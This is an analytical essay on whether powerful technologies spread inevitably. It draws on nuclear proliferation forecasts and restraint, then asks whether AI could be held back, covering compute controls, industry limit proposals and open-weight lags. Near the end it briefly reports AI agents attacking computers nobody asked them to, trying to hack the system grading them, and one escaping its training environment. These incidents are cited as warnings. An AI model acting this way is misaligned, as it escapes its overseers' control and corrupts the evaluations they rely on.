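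Rejecting alternative outcomes doesn't make experts wrong, since someone with a correct theory should reject many of them too. But Tetlock and Lebow's experiments suggest that experts also neglect possibilities they would take seriously if they thought about them. In one experiment, on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, experts gave violent endings a higher total probability when they considered different kinds one at a time than when they considered them all together.

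Imagining alternative outcomes can also make them seem too likely. Suppose an expert gives the actual outcome a 70% chance and then gives eight alternatives 10% each. The total is 150%, so some of these numbers must be too high. Tetlock and Lebow found that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them. An opponent of a new technology who thinks up eight ways the car might never have caught on could easily make the same mistake. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why the outcome happened and why the alternatives did not, then balancing the two answers.

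### Refused, or never worth having?

When critics object that the record omits failures, determinists can reasonably reply that many abandoned technologies didn't work or cost more than they were worth. The argument from past technologies concerns only those that benefit their adopters, so useless ones don't belong in the count. In the example of 100 technologies, if 30 of the 40 that did not spread were useless, then 60 of the 70 worthwhile ones spread, or 86%. If only 10 were useless, the rate is 60 of 90, or 67%. Judging usefulness by whether a technology spread would be circular, because it would count all 40 as useless and make the rate 60 of 60.

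The reason early electric cars declined is disputed. Maas writes that they had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A commenter on his essay found this deeply implausible and blamed batteries, whose energy density has risen about fivefold since 1990 alone. Another reader replied that the causes are hard to separate, because electric cars seemed feminine partly due to their shorter journeys and lack of a hand crank, and more demand might have funded better batteries.

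The commenter probably has the better explanation of why petrol cars won. Their advantage in range was large and easy to measure, while nobody has measured the effect of masculinity. Still, the reply makes an important point, because batteries, like solar panels, improve with investment. Makers of laptops and phones paid for much of the progress in lithium-ion batteries before carmakers used them. The batteries of 1910 were a real obstacle, but they don't show how good batteries would have been by 1950 with steady investment.

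Maas thinks people too often assume that a government dropped a project because it could never have worked, and would have raced ahead if it had seen a chance. Fischhoff's results give some reason to suspect this, since students judged an outcome more likely when told it had happened, whichever outcome it was. Once people know that nobody built an atomic aircraft, the idea may look sillier than it did to the engineers working on it. Maas accepts that some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Others ended because of infighting or political instability, and he thinks treaties, public pressure or concerns about risk were decisive in only a few.

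Several kinds of evidence would help to tell refusal from failure:

- **Records from the time of the decision.** If officials expected a weapon to work and cancelled it anyway, that is evidence of refusal. Private memos are better than speeches, because a government that has run out of money may prefer to talk about its principles.
- **Other places.** Maas reports that England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Such mills were running on the Continent, so the machine worked. Cheap labour might still have made it less attractive in England.
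- **What happened when the obstacle went away.** If a government lifts a ban and buyers rush in, the ban was probably what had held the technology back. If nobody comes, it may have had little to offer.
- **Costs compared with the alternatives of the day.** An engineer can sometimes estimate whether a design could have competed using the materials then available.

Costs are the hardest of these to interpret, because opponents can raise them. Investors who expect protests or a ban will want a higher return or stay away, and safety rules can add years to construction. An accountant may then cancel the project as unprofitable, and the file will contain nothing about protesters. A technology can be both refused and unprofitable, and there may be no good answer to which one stopped it. It is more useful to ask whether the project would have been profitable without the opposition.

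Lists of technologies that people held back also have selection effects. Maas searched for cases of restraint, so his list can't show how common restraint is. It also mixes restraint with other kinds of delay, such as that of the flying shuttle, which weavers did without for five thousand years until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Military projects are probably overrepresented, because governments keep archives and firms often don't. The most dramatic refusals, such as Japan's restrictions on guns, may be better known than many ordinary technologies that succeeded.

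Some candidates for a list of refused technologies may never have been real options. In *Technically Lost*, Maas sets aside "memory mirages", inventions that people think the world has lost but that probably never worked as described. One is Starlite, a heat-resistant material whose properties may not have been as good as promised. A list of refused technologies could include many similar inventions, since an inventor's claims for a machine that nobody built are hard to disprove.

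A better estimate would start from a list fixed in advance, such as every project a research agency funded in a given year, and follow each project to its end. The sample would then not depend on which technologies people remember, and it would supply the missing denominator, the total number of projects funded. It would still leave out ideas that never got funding, and researchers would have to work out why each abandoned project stopped.

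## Nuclear weapons: forecasts of spread and what happened

From the 1940s on, American intelligence analysts and outside experts recorded which countries they expected to build nuclear weapons, so we can check their forecasts against what happened. Most expected the weapons to spread to far more countries than they have.

In a 1960 pamphlet Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, claimed that every country able to build an atomic bomb had given in to "the temptation" and built one. Four countries had tested a bomb by then. Based on four cases out of four, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6 chance, or 83%, that the next able country would do the same. But in 1962 the British analysts Leonard Beaton and John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and was hostile to having one. Counting Canada, which Healey had left out, lowers the estimate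 to 5/7, or 71%.

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many others might follow as production costs fell. A month later Kennedy warned reporters that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA listed ten further countries with the potential and the incentive to do the same: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain.

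| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963 | Eight new nuclear states within ten years | Two of the eight by 1973 (China and Israel), and two later (India and South Africa) |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Six at the start of the decade and at most eight by its end |
| Beaton, 1966 | 32 nuclear states by 1995 | Six to eight, depending on how one counts India and Pakistan |
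| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries able and motivated | Two of the ten (Pakistan and South Africa) |

### Who was wrong, and how

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, compared these forecasts and many others with events, using declassified US intelligence estimates and English-language work by independent experts from 1945 onward. The comparison is qualitative, not statistical, and leaves out Soviet and Chinese forecasters. He found that forecasters were persistently too pessimistic about how far the bomb would spread. If every country once ranked as a leading suspect had built it, there would be at least 19 nuclear states. The worst misses were Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which forecasters had at some point treated as certain to build the bomb.

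Independent experts made less accurate forecasts than intelligence analysts. In 1960 the CIA put seven countries, including Italy, Norway and Switzerland, in a second tier that could build the bomb but had no interest in it. The same year the National Planning Association, an American research group, scored countries on technology and industry and concluded that 12 of them could produce plutonium weapons within five years. The association explained its method, which Yusuf found almost no other forecaster did, and he thinks Beaton's figure of 32 was little more than conjecture. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, intelligence analysts became about as pessimistic as other forecasters.

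Yusuf attributes much of the error to forecasters not separating a country's ability to build the bomb from its desire to do so. He also writes that no projection doubted that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread. That seems too strong, since the second tier in the CIA's 1960 forecast listed countries that the agency expected to abstain.

McNamara's memo shows how much the distinction between ability and motive matters. He rated countries on both, putting China's motives at "high" and Israel's at "moderate to high". Of the eight countries he rated, only those two had a bomb ten years later. Kennedy left the ratings out when he spoke to reporters, and his much larger forecast is the one people remember.

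Forecasters also underestimated some nuclear programs. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. China's 1964 test used highly enriched uranium, which American analysts had not expected China to have before 1966. So forecasters overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb and underestimated how fast a great power that wanted it would get it. A determinist can fairly cite the second error as evidence.

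Some forecasts may have failed because people acted on them. Logan, writing in U.S. News, quotes Kennedy as "haunted by the feeling" that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975 "unless we are successful". Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear tests, and McNamara's memo compared the prospects with and without one. A forecast of what will happen without a policy isn't refuted if governments adopt the policy and the predicted outcome doesn't occur. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued similarly in 2014 that China's test did push other countries towards the bomb, but that American pressure then stopped most of them. If he is right, the fears were reasonable, but the spread wasn't inevitable given what Washington could do to prevent it.

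### Counting the states that stopped

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Carl Robichaud, in his Asterisk essay, estimates that about two dozen others keep some ability to build them. So nine of roughly 33 able countries, or 27%, have nuclear weapons, compared with Healey's four out of four.

Many other countries took steps that could have led to a nuclear weapon, then gave up. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) reports that, on the most inclusive count, 39 states have at some time engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a bomb. Ten succeeded, 28 gave up, and the remaining one is presumably Iran.

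These counts depend on definitions. The 39 include countries that never decided to pursue a weapon, while Robichaud refers to about a dozen that seriously considered or pursued one from the 1950s on. If only half of the 28 had been serious, the success rate would rise from 26% to 42% (10 of 24). The dates are uncertain too. Israel has never announced a test. India exploded a device in 1974, described the explosion as peaceful, and declared itself a nuclear power only in 1998. Robichaud dates the dismantling of South Africa's six bombs to 1989, and Pelopidas to 1990–91.

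Pelopidas also points to a fall in the number of nuclear states during the 1990s. Excluding India, he counts ten in 1991 and six in 1996. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited weapons when the Soviet Union broke up and sent them to Russia. These three are weaker examples because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. South Africa, the fourth, is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons it had built itself.

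Uncertain coding matters a great deal in statistical studies of what causes proliferation. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, argue that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under different start and end dates. They add that researchers overlook prestige and the power of bureaucracies, and often use poor proxies for what they do measure. Because only ten countries have succeeded in acquiring nuclear weapons, recoding two or three cases can change a result. The warning applies both to claims that a policy worked and to claims that it did nothing, since they rest on the same thin data.

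### A history told as proliferation

Pelopidas thinks the forecasts went wrong partly because experts read nuclear history as a history of proliferation. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed the word from biology in 1961. Cells proliferate by dividing, without anyone deciding it, and uncontrolled proliferation results in cancer. The metaphor suggests that the bomb spreads by itself, that one case sets off the next, and that outsiders can at most slow the process. Experts who disagree about most other questions share this picture. Kenneth Waltz, who thought that more nuclear states would make the world more peaceful, still expected their number to keep rising.

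Expecting nuclear weapons to spread affects which surprises people remember. Experts recall the tests they failed to predict, such as India's in 1998, and forget the times a government surprised them by stopping. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, American intelligence officials stayed suspicious long after inspectors had finished. When inspectors found no such weapons in Iraq in 2003, many experts first suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion. This resembles Fischhoff's creeping determinism, except that here the experts had trouble accepting an outcome that didn't fit their expectations.

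There is also little sign of the supposed chain reaction. Egypt began a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, when its conventional forces were much stronger than Israel's and few people knew of an Israeli bomb project. By the early 1970s Egypt had lost the 1967 war, the Israeli programme was better known and Moscow had given no firm guarantee. Yet Egypt then abandoned its nuclear ambitions. Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) notes more generally that experts keep predicting cascades whose worst cases don't happen.

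Pelopidas probably gives the word "proliferation" too much credit for the belief that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread. Healey's pamphlet and the lists made by the CIA and the National Planning Association came before Wohlstetter used the metaphor, and Pelopidas allows that it was only one source of the belief. His stronger point is that an expert who assumes the number of nuclear-armed countries will keep rising will treat every decision to stop as an exception, though most countries that started weapons programs have stopped.

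### Why so few countries built the bomb

Some explanations of this restraint credit what governments did to one another, such as offering guarantees, imposing controls, signing treaties and making threats. Others hold that most governments never much wanted the bomb. It matters which is right because the argument from past technologies concerns technologies that reward their adopters, and if most governments did not want the bomb, it may not be one of them.

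The United States and the Soviet Union promised to defend their allies, who then had less need for bombs of their own. Yusuf considers the superpowers' role one of the most important influences on the pace of proliferation. But Britain and France built the bomb despite American protection, and Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes without such a promise.

The American security guarantee is a doubtful explanation for nuclear restraint even in Japan, the standard example. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, reports the political scientist Etel Solingen's finding that Japanese interest in the bomb bore little relation to how reliable the guarantee seemed. Potter doesn't think her evidence is conclusive, but notes that the few statistical studies broadly agree with her.

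India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded with controls, listing equipment they would sell only under international inspection. Robichaud thinks these controls made a bomb slower, costlier and riskier to build. Pakistan and North Korea still built bombs, and a Pakistani engineer, A. Q. Khan, ran a black market in the technology. But Pelopidas observes that later weapons projects have tended to take longer and fail more often, although the technology is easier to obtain.

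Civil nuclear technology does not naturally lead to a bomb either. According to Pelopidas, more states ended their nuclear activities after acquiring a research reactor than before. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a country with nuclear power stations has more of the skills needed to build a bomb, but a secret weapons project there is also more likely to be discovered, and the country has more to lose from sanctions.

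Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five that had already tested them promise not to pass them on, and to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, and the only nuclear-armed states outside the treaty are India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. But countries chose whether to join, and Potter cites a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, who found that states signed sooner if they faced few threats or would have struggled to build a bomb. Such states were less likely to build one anyway, so comparing members with non-members makes the treaty look more effective than it is.

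The remaining evidence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect is mixed. Solingen found that most of the nine states she examined had chosen to remain non-nuclear before they ratified it. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued the bomb as members. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were slightly less likely to pursue weapons, but that the treaty offset this by spreading civil technology. Philipp Bleek found that signing had no effect on whether states started a programme, but that members that had started one were less likely to finish. If he is right, a study that looked only at which states start programmes would miss this effect.

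**Sanctions and force.** Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The bombing didn't end Iraq's efforts. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme there and destroyed it. The UN has authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud concedes that sanctions have a mixed record in hard cases, but thinks the prospect of them has deterred other governments. That could well be true, but it is nearly impossible to check, because a government deterred by the prospect of sanctions may leave no record of having considered nuclear weapons.

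In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons, and governments increasingly came to regard forgoing them as proper behaviour. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities declined after 1960, and they partly credit the new norm. They think it had the strongest effect on countries that became independent later and had never come to believe they were entitled to the bomb. But most of those countries were also too poor to build one. Potter reports that most of the 13 case studies in another project found little evidence that norms alone explain much.

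Jacques Hymans argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty appears to have succeeded because few leaders have wanted nuclear weapons. He thinks a government seeks the bomb when it has an unusual kind of leader, a nationalist moved by both fear and pride. Etel Solingen argues that governing coalitions that depend on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear programmes because these could jeopardise both. Ukraine's leaders in the early 1990s, for example, worried more about economic collapse than invasion, and knew they would lose access to foreign capital if they kept the weapons. In Belarus the head of state, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons immoral and unnecessary.

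Lack of demand probably explains the largest number of abstentions, because most countries never tried to get nuclear weapons. It explains less about the 28 that started and stopped, since they had seen some reason to try. Lack of demand is also hard to separate from the other causes, because security guarantees, sanctions and trade all change what a leader wants, as anti-nuclear movements did in some countries. For example, a finance minister who argues against the bomb for fear of losing foreign investors shows weak demand, but the investors' home governments helped to produce it.

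### The determinist reading

Determinists can accept all of these figures and still argue that nuclear weapons support their view. Barnett and colleagues treat the weapons as the true test because, unlike nuclear power, they have no substitute. They point out that nuclear weapons are orders of magnitude more powerful than any alternative, and that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent it.

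The determinist view has considerable support. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. By 1964 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had tested one, and none has ever come close to giving up its weapons. The American proposal of 1946 for international control failed, and Robichaud quotes Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, as certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Counting states also understates the spread, because the nine nuclear-armed states are home to nearly half of the world's people. Many other states are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, so a determinist can argue that they found a substitute for having their own.

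That reply works for Japan and Germany, but not for Sweden or Switzerland, which belonged to no alliance, or for Egypt, which had a hostile neighbour with a nuclear programme. Dafoe's account of competition predicts that states with close and threatening rivals will adopt a powerful weapon. India and Pakistan fit it well. Egypt is the sort of country that should fit it best, but it did not build a nuclear weapon.

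Determinists could answer that nuclear weapons are less useful than they seem, since a state can hardly use them to take territory or grow rich. This is plausible, and it would explain why so many governments did without them. But the bomb would then be a poor test case for Barnett and colleagues, because its possession by nine states would be weak evidence about technologies that do offer an overwhelming advantage. If the bomb does offer one, most countries able to build it have turned that advantage down. Barnett and colleagues would have a stronger case if they limited the claim to great powers in direct rivalry, which built the bomb as soon as they could and kept it.

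### States, warheads and use in war

Much of the disagreement about whether people "controlled" nuclear weapons comes from not distinguishing between the number of states that have them, the number of warheads, and their use in war. These have had very different histories.

Governments were much worse at limiting warheads than at limiting the number of nuclear states. At the end of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union had some 57,000 between them. Early forecasts of arsenals were also wrong. In 1957 American analysts predicted up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the real number was four. Yusuf found that such exaggerated estimates helped to justify a larger American build-up than deterrence needed, so a false belief in an arms race helped to create one. Treaties and the end of the Cold War have since cut arsenals by nearly four-fifths. A determinist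 can reply that both countries still have far more than enough warheads, and that no agreement ever threatened to eliminate their arsenals entirely.

Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report little systematic evidence that the nuclear powers' policies and postures meaningfully affect the spread of nuclear weapons. The disarmament pledge in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) rests partly on the idea that large arsenals encourage other countries to arm. If Gartzke and Kroenig are right, disarmament and preventing the spread of the weapons needn't depend on each other to succeed.

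Pessimists were most wrong about the use of nuclear weapons in war. John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the bomb and helped to found game theory, believed that nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable. According to Life magazine's 1957 obituary of him, he wanted the United States to strike first and soon, while the Soviet Union had few bombs and the war would be less terrible. That reasoning holds only if war is nearly certain. If the chance of war was 30%, striking first would have raised it to 100%. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

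Many scholars explain this by a nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using the weapons is unthinkable, which goes beyond the fear of retaliation. Robichaud describes leaders who recoiled when officials showed them what nuclear war would involve. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist who has done most to develop the idea, points out that the United States also did not use the weapons against opponents that could not have retaliated with their own, such as Vietnam. The strength of the taboo is uncertain. In survey experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many more Americans preferred a nuclear strike when told it was much more likely to succeed than a conventional one.

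Others think the bomb keeps the peace by making war too destructive. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann contrasts this view with the worry that more nuclear states mean more chances of nuclear war and of terrorists getting a weapon. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 can't settle the question, because it could also be due to luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the probability of avoiding one for 81 years would have been 44%. At 5% a year, it would have been under 2%. The long peace is therefore good evidence against von Neumann but poor evidence that the danger is small, since even a 1% annual chance would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war in the next century.

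### The position in 2026

The nine nuclear states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, 4,012 of them deployed with missiles and aircraft, and more than 2,000 were on high alert. The total has fallen nearly every year since the Cold War, but SIPRI expects it to start rising because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* quotes the institute's director, Karim Haggag, as more worried by the rising risk than reassured by the lower numbers.

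The limits on the US and Russian arsenals, the two largest, have also ended. New START, the last treaty that capped them, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two governments could extend it only once, which they did in 2021, and it expired in February 2026.

The NPT is in trouble too, though its members have stayed in it. In May 2026 its review conference ended without agreement for the third consecutive time. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's internationally inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for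 this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, is calmer. He notes that a single regional dispute also sank each of the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and argues that review conferences shouldn't focus on such disputes.

Iran's case supports both sides of the argument about restraint. Iran still has no bomb after decades of work, which suggests that pressure and inspection can long delay a determined government. But two nuclear-armed states bombed it, and other governments may conclude that they would be safer with nuclear weapons. Ukraine sent its Soviet warheads to Russia, which later invaded it. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and its leader fell in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign. North Korea, which continued its programme, has not been attacked.

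SIPRI notes that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow if Iran built a bomb, and polls in South Korea have for years found majorities in favour of the country having its own. Past experience is a reason to discount such talk. No country has joined the nuclear states since North Korea's first test in 2006. Yusuf predicted in 2009 that the nuclear world of 2020 could look much like the current one, and it did. But Popper's warning about trends applies here too. The trend held while American guarantees were credible, the great powers broadly agreed about proliferation and the largest arsenals were shrinking. In 2026 none of those conditions is as secure as it was when Yusuf wrote.

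## How far the nuclear case applies to AI

Opponents of AI development often point to nuclear weapons as evidence that people can refuse a powerful technology. Their argument has four steps.

1. Forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread to many states.
2. Most of the states able to build them held back.
3. AI resembles nuclear weapons in whatever made this restraint possible.
4. So states could also hold back from AI, or at least from its most dangerous forms.

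The record supports steps 1 and 2. Step 3 has the same weakness as the determinist's claim of resemblance, since both depend on a judgment about which resemblances matter. A determinist can also answer that the bomb is a rare exception. Carl Robichaud draws a hopeful lesson for AI from it, but he concedes in his Asterisk essay that virtually every other invention of the 1940s spread worldwide, including the jet engine, radar, the microwave oven and the electronic computer. If those four and the bomb were the whole record, Laplace's rule would give the next technology about a 71% chance of spreading. So the bomb can't show that restraint is common, and opponents of determinism need reasons to think that AI is more like the bomb than like the inventions that spread.

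### Uranium and computing power

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only a few kinds of plant can make either, so inspectors and export officials can concentrate on those plants. Robichaud thinks computing power is the most likely equivalent for AI, because training a leading model takes large clusters of servers that outsiders can find and watch. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also compare AI chips to uranium. They want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location, so that terrorists and small hostile states can't get them.

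The comparison with nuclear weapons weakens over time. No improvement in bomb design has removed the need for several kilograms of fissile material, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks gains in efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If the computing power needed halved every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years, and an inspector who watched only the largest clusters would miss it. A cap on computing power would then have to tighten every year to keep the same systems out of reach.

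Inspectors also need to know what to look for. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect civilian nuclear sites because experts agree on what a safe reactor is, what an accident is, and which activities lead towards a bomb. OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need a similar agency. Robichaud objected that there was no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe, or even on whether to monitor them.

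Some leading developers are now trying to reach an agreement to limit AI. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, who had once said that technology happens because it is possible, proposed a limit with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number means a better model.

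Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later by publishing his company's own figures, but he argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. It reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. He adds that companies could easily game the number, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Nuclear inspection is easier because a kilogram of plutonium is the same in every laboratory.

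Altman and Brockman also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary on their post, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh a criticism of making each step conditional on safeguards, but it is fair if each company judges its own safeguards.

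Weak early rules can be strengthened later. Robichaud compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, and thinks it took three decades, India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to build something stronger. There may be less time with AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He was worried about a swarm more capable than one that had already caused trouble that year, but no better behaved.

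### What countries would give up

Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and under the treaty countries kept the right to reactors in exchange for giving up the bomb. Separating civilian from military uses would offer less protection with AI. Robichaud points out that safety experts worry as much about a powerful civilian system with the wrong goals as about a military one.

A country may also lose more by refusing AI than by refusing the bomb. Countries that gave up the bomb lost little income, and if Solingen is right, some gave it up partly to protect their trade. A country that gave up AI might fall behind in medicine, software and economic growth, the sort of advantage that Barnett and colleagues think nobody can resist. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti replies that people would not enjoy the new wealth, because superintelligent machines would soon run the economy for themselves,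 and that modern societies already forgo valuable things, such as nuclear power and new housing, out of caution.

Borretti's prediction about AI will persuade only people who already expect to lose control of it, since an investor who expects to keep control still sees a profit. His point about caution is stronger, because regulators have stopped profitable things. But a country that restricts AI may fear that a rival's AI will overpower it, a fear that a town blocking new housing doesn't have.

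Opponents have a better reply than either, which is that much of AI's civilian value comes from systems that already exist or are only slightly better. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would let people keep these systems, just as the treaty let countries keep their power stations. But companies approach superintelligence through a series of improvements, each of which brings in revenue. The step from a reactor to a bomb brings a country no revenue, and AI development has no obvious counterpart to it.

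People also had better evidence for fearing the bomb than they have for fearing AI. The taboo against using it grew as they learned what it had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Robichaud compares AI with nuclear science in the 1930s, when leading scientists could see the potential for harm but nobody knew what form it might take. The warnings since he wrote have been much smaller than Hiroshima. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. It hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, which he admits makes it easy to dismiss.

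Small warnings can still change what a company does. OpenAI reports that in September 2026 it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. A large disaster wouldn't necessarily lead to more restraint, because Hiroshima helped create the taboo against using nuclear weapons but also spurred Stalin to build his own bomb.

### Few leaders and many followers

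Borretti thinks people had a better case for calling the spread of the bomb inevitable than they do for AI. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted one, and even North Korea eventually built one. Only the United States and China are competing to build the most advanced AI, and Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" By his account, so few researchers can advance it that they keep moving among the same companies. This would make an agreement easier to reach, though it also spreads ideas between companies.

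The US government has already reached an agreement with most of the important American developers at once. In September 2026 six firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit what the firms may build.

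But Borretti doesn't consider which countries are in the lead. The great powers built the bomb as soon as they could, and nearly all the countries that held back were smaller. The two strongest rivals also lead in AI, so the nuclear record gives the least reason to expect restraint from the countries where it would matter most.

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave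 no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Such talks don't necessarily lead to limits soon. After Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, their combined arsenals kept growing for about two more decades.

Companies have found it hard to hold back alone. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics later held this against it, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want the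 industry to slow down, and proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The leaders' support for limits also invites suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Those behind could easily see a cap agreed by the leaders as a way to keep them there. India had a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons, and never joined.

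In AI, the followers are a few months behind the leaders. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. For each of these open models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model on public sale first reaching the same score and the open model's release. The lag was 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

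Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Even ten months is much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests.

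AI differs most from the bomb in how easily it can be copied. Knowledge of bomb design escaped secrecy early, but a bomb also needs fissile material, which can't be copied. Once a company publishes a model's weights, others can run and modify the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. Governments could forbid publication, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

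Computing power still limits what people can do with a copy of a model. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Controls on chips could therefore limit how widely people use a model even after its weights have spread, but they would do little against someone who needs to run only a few copies.

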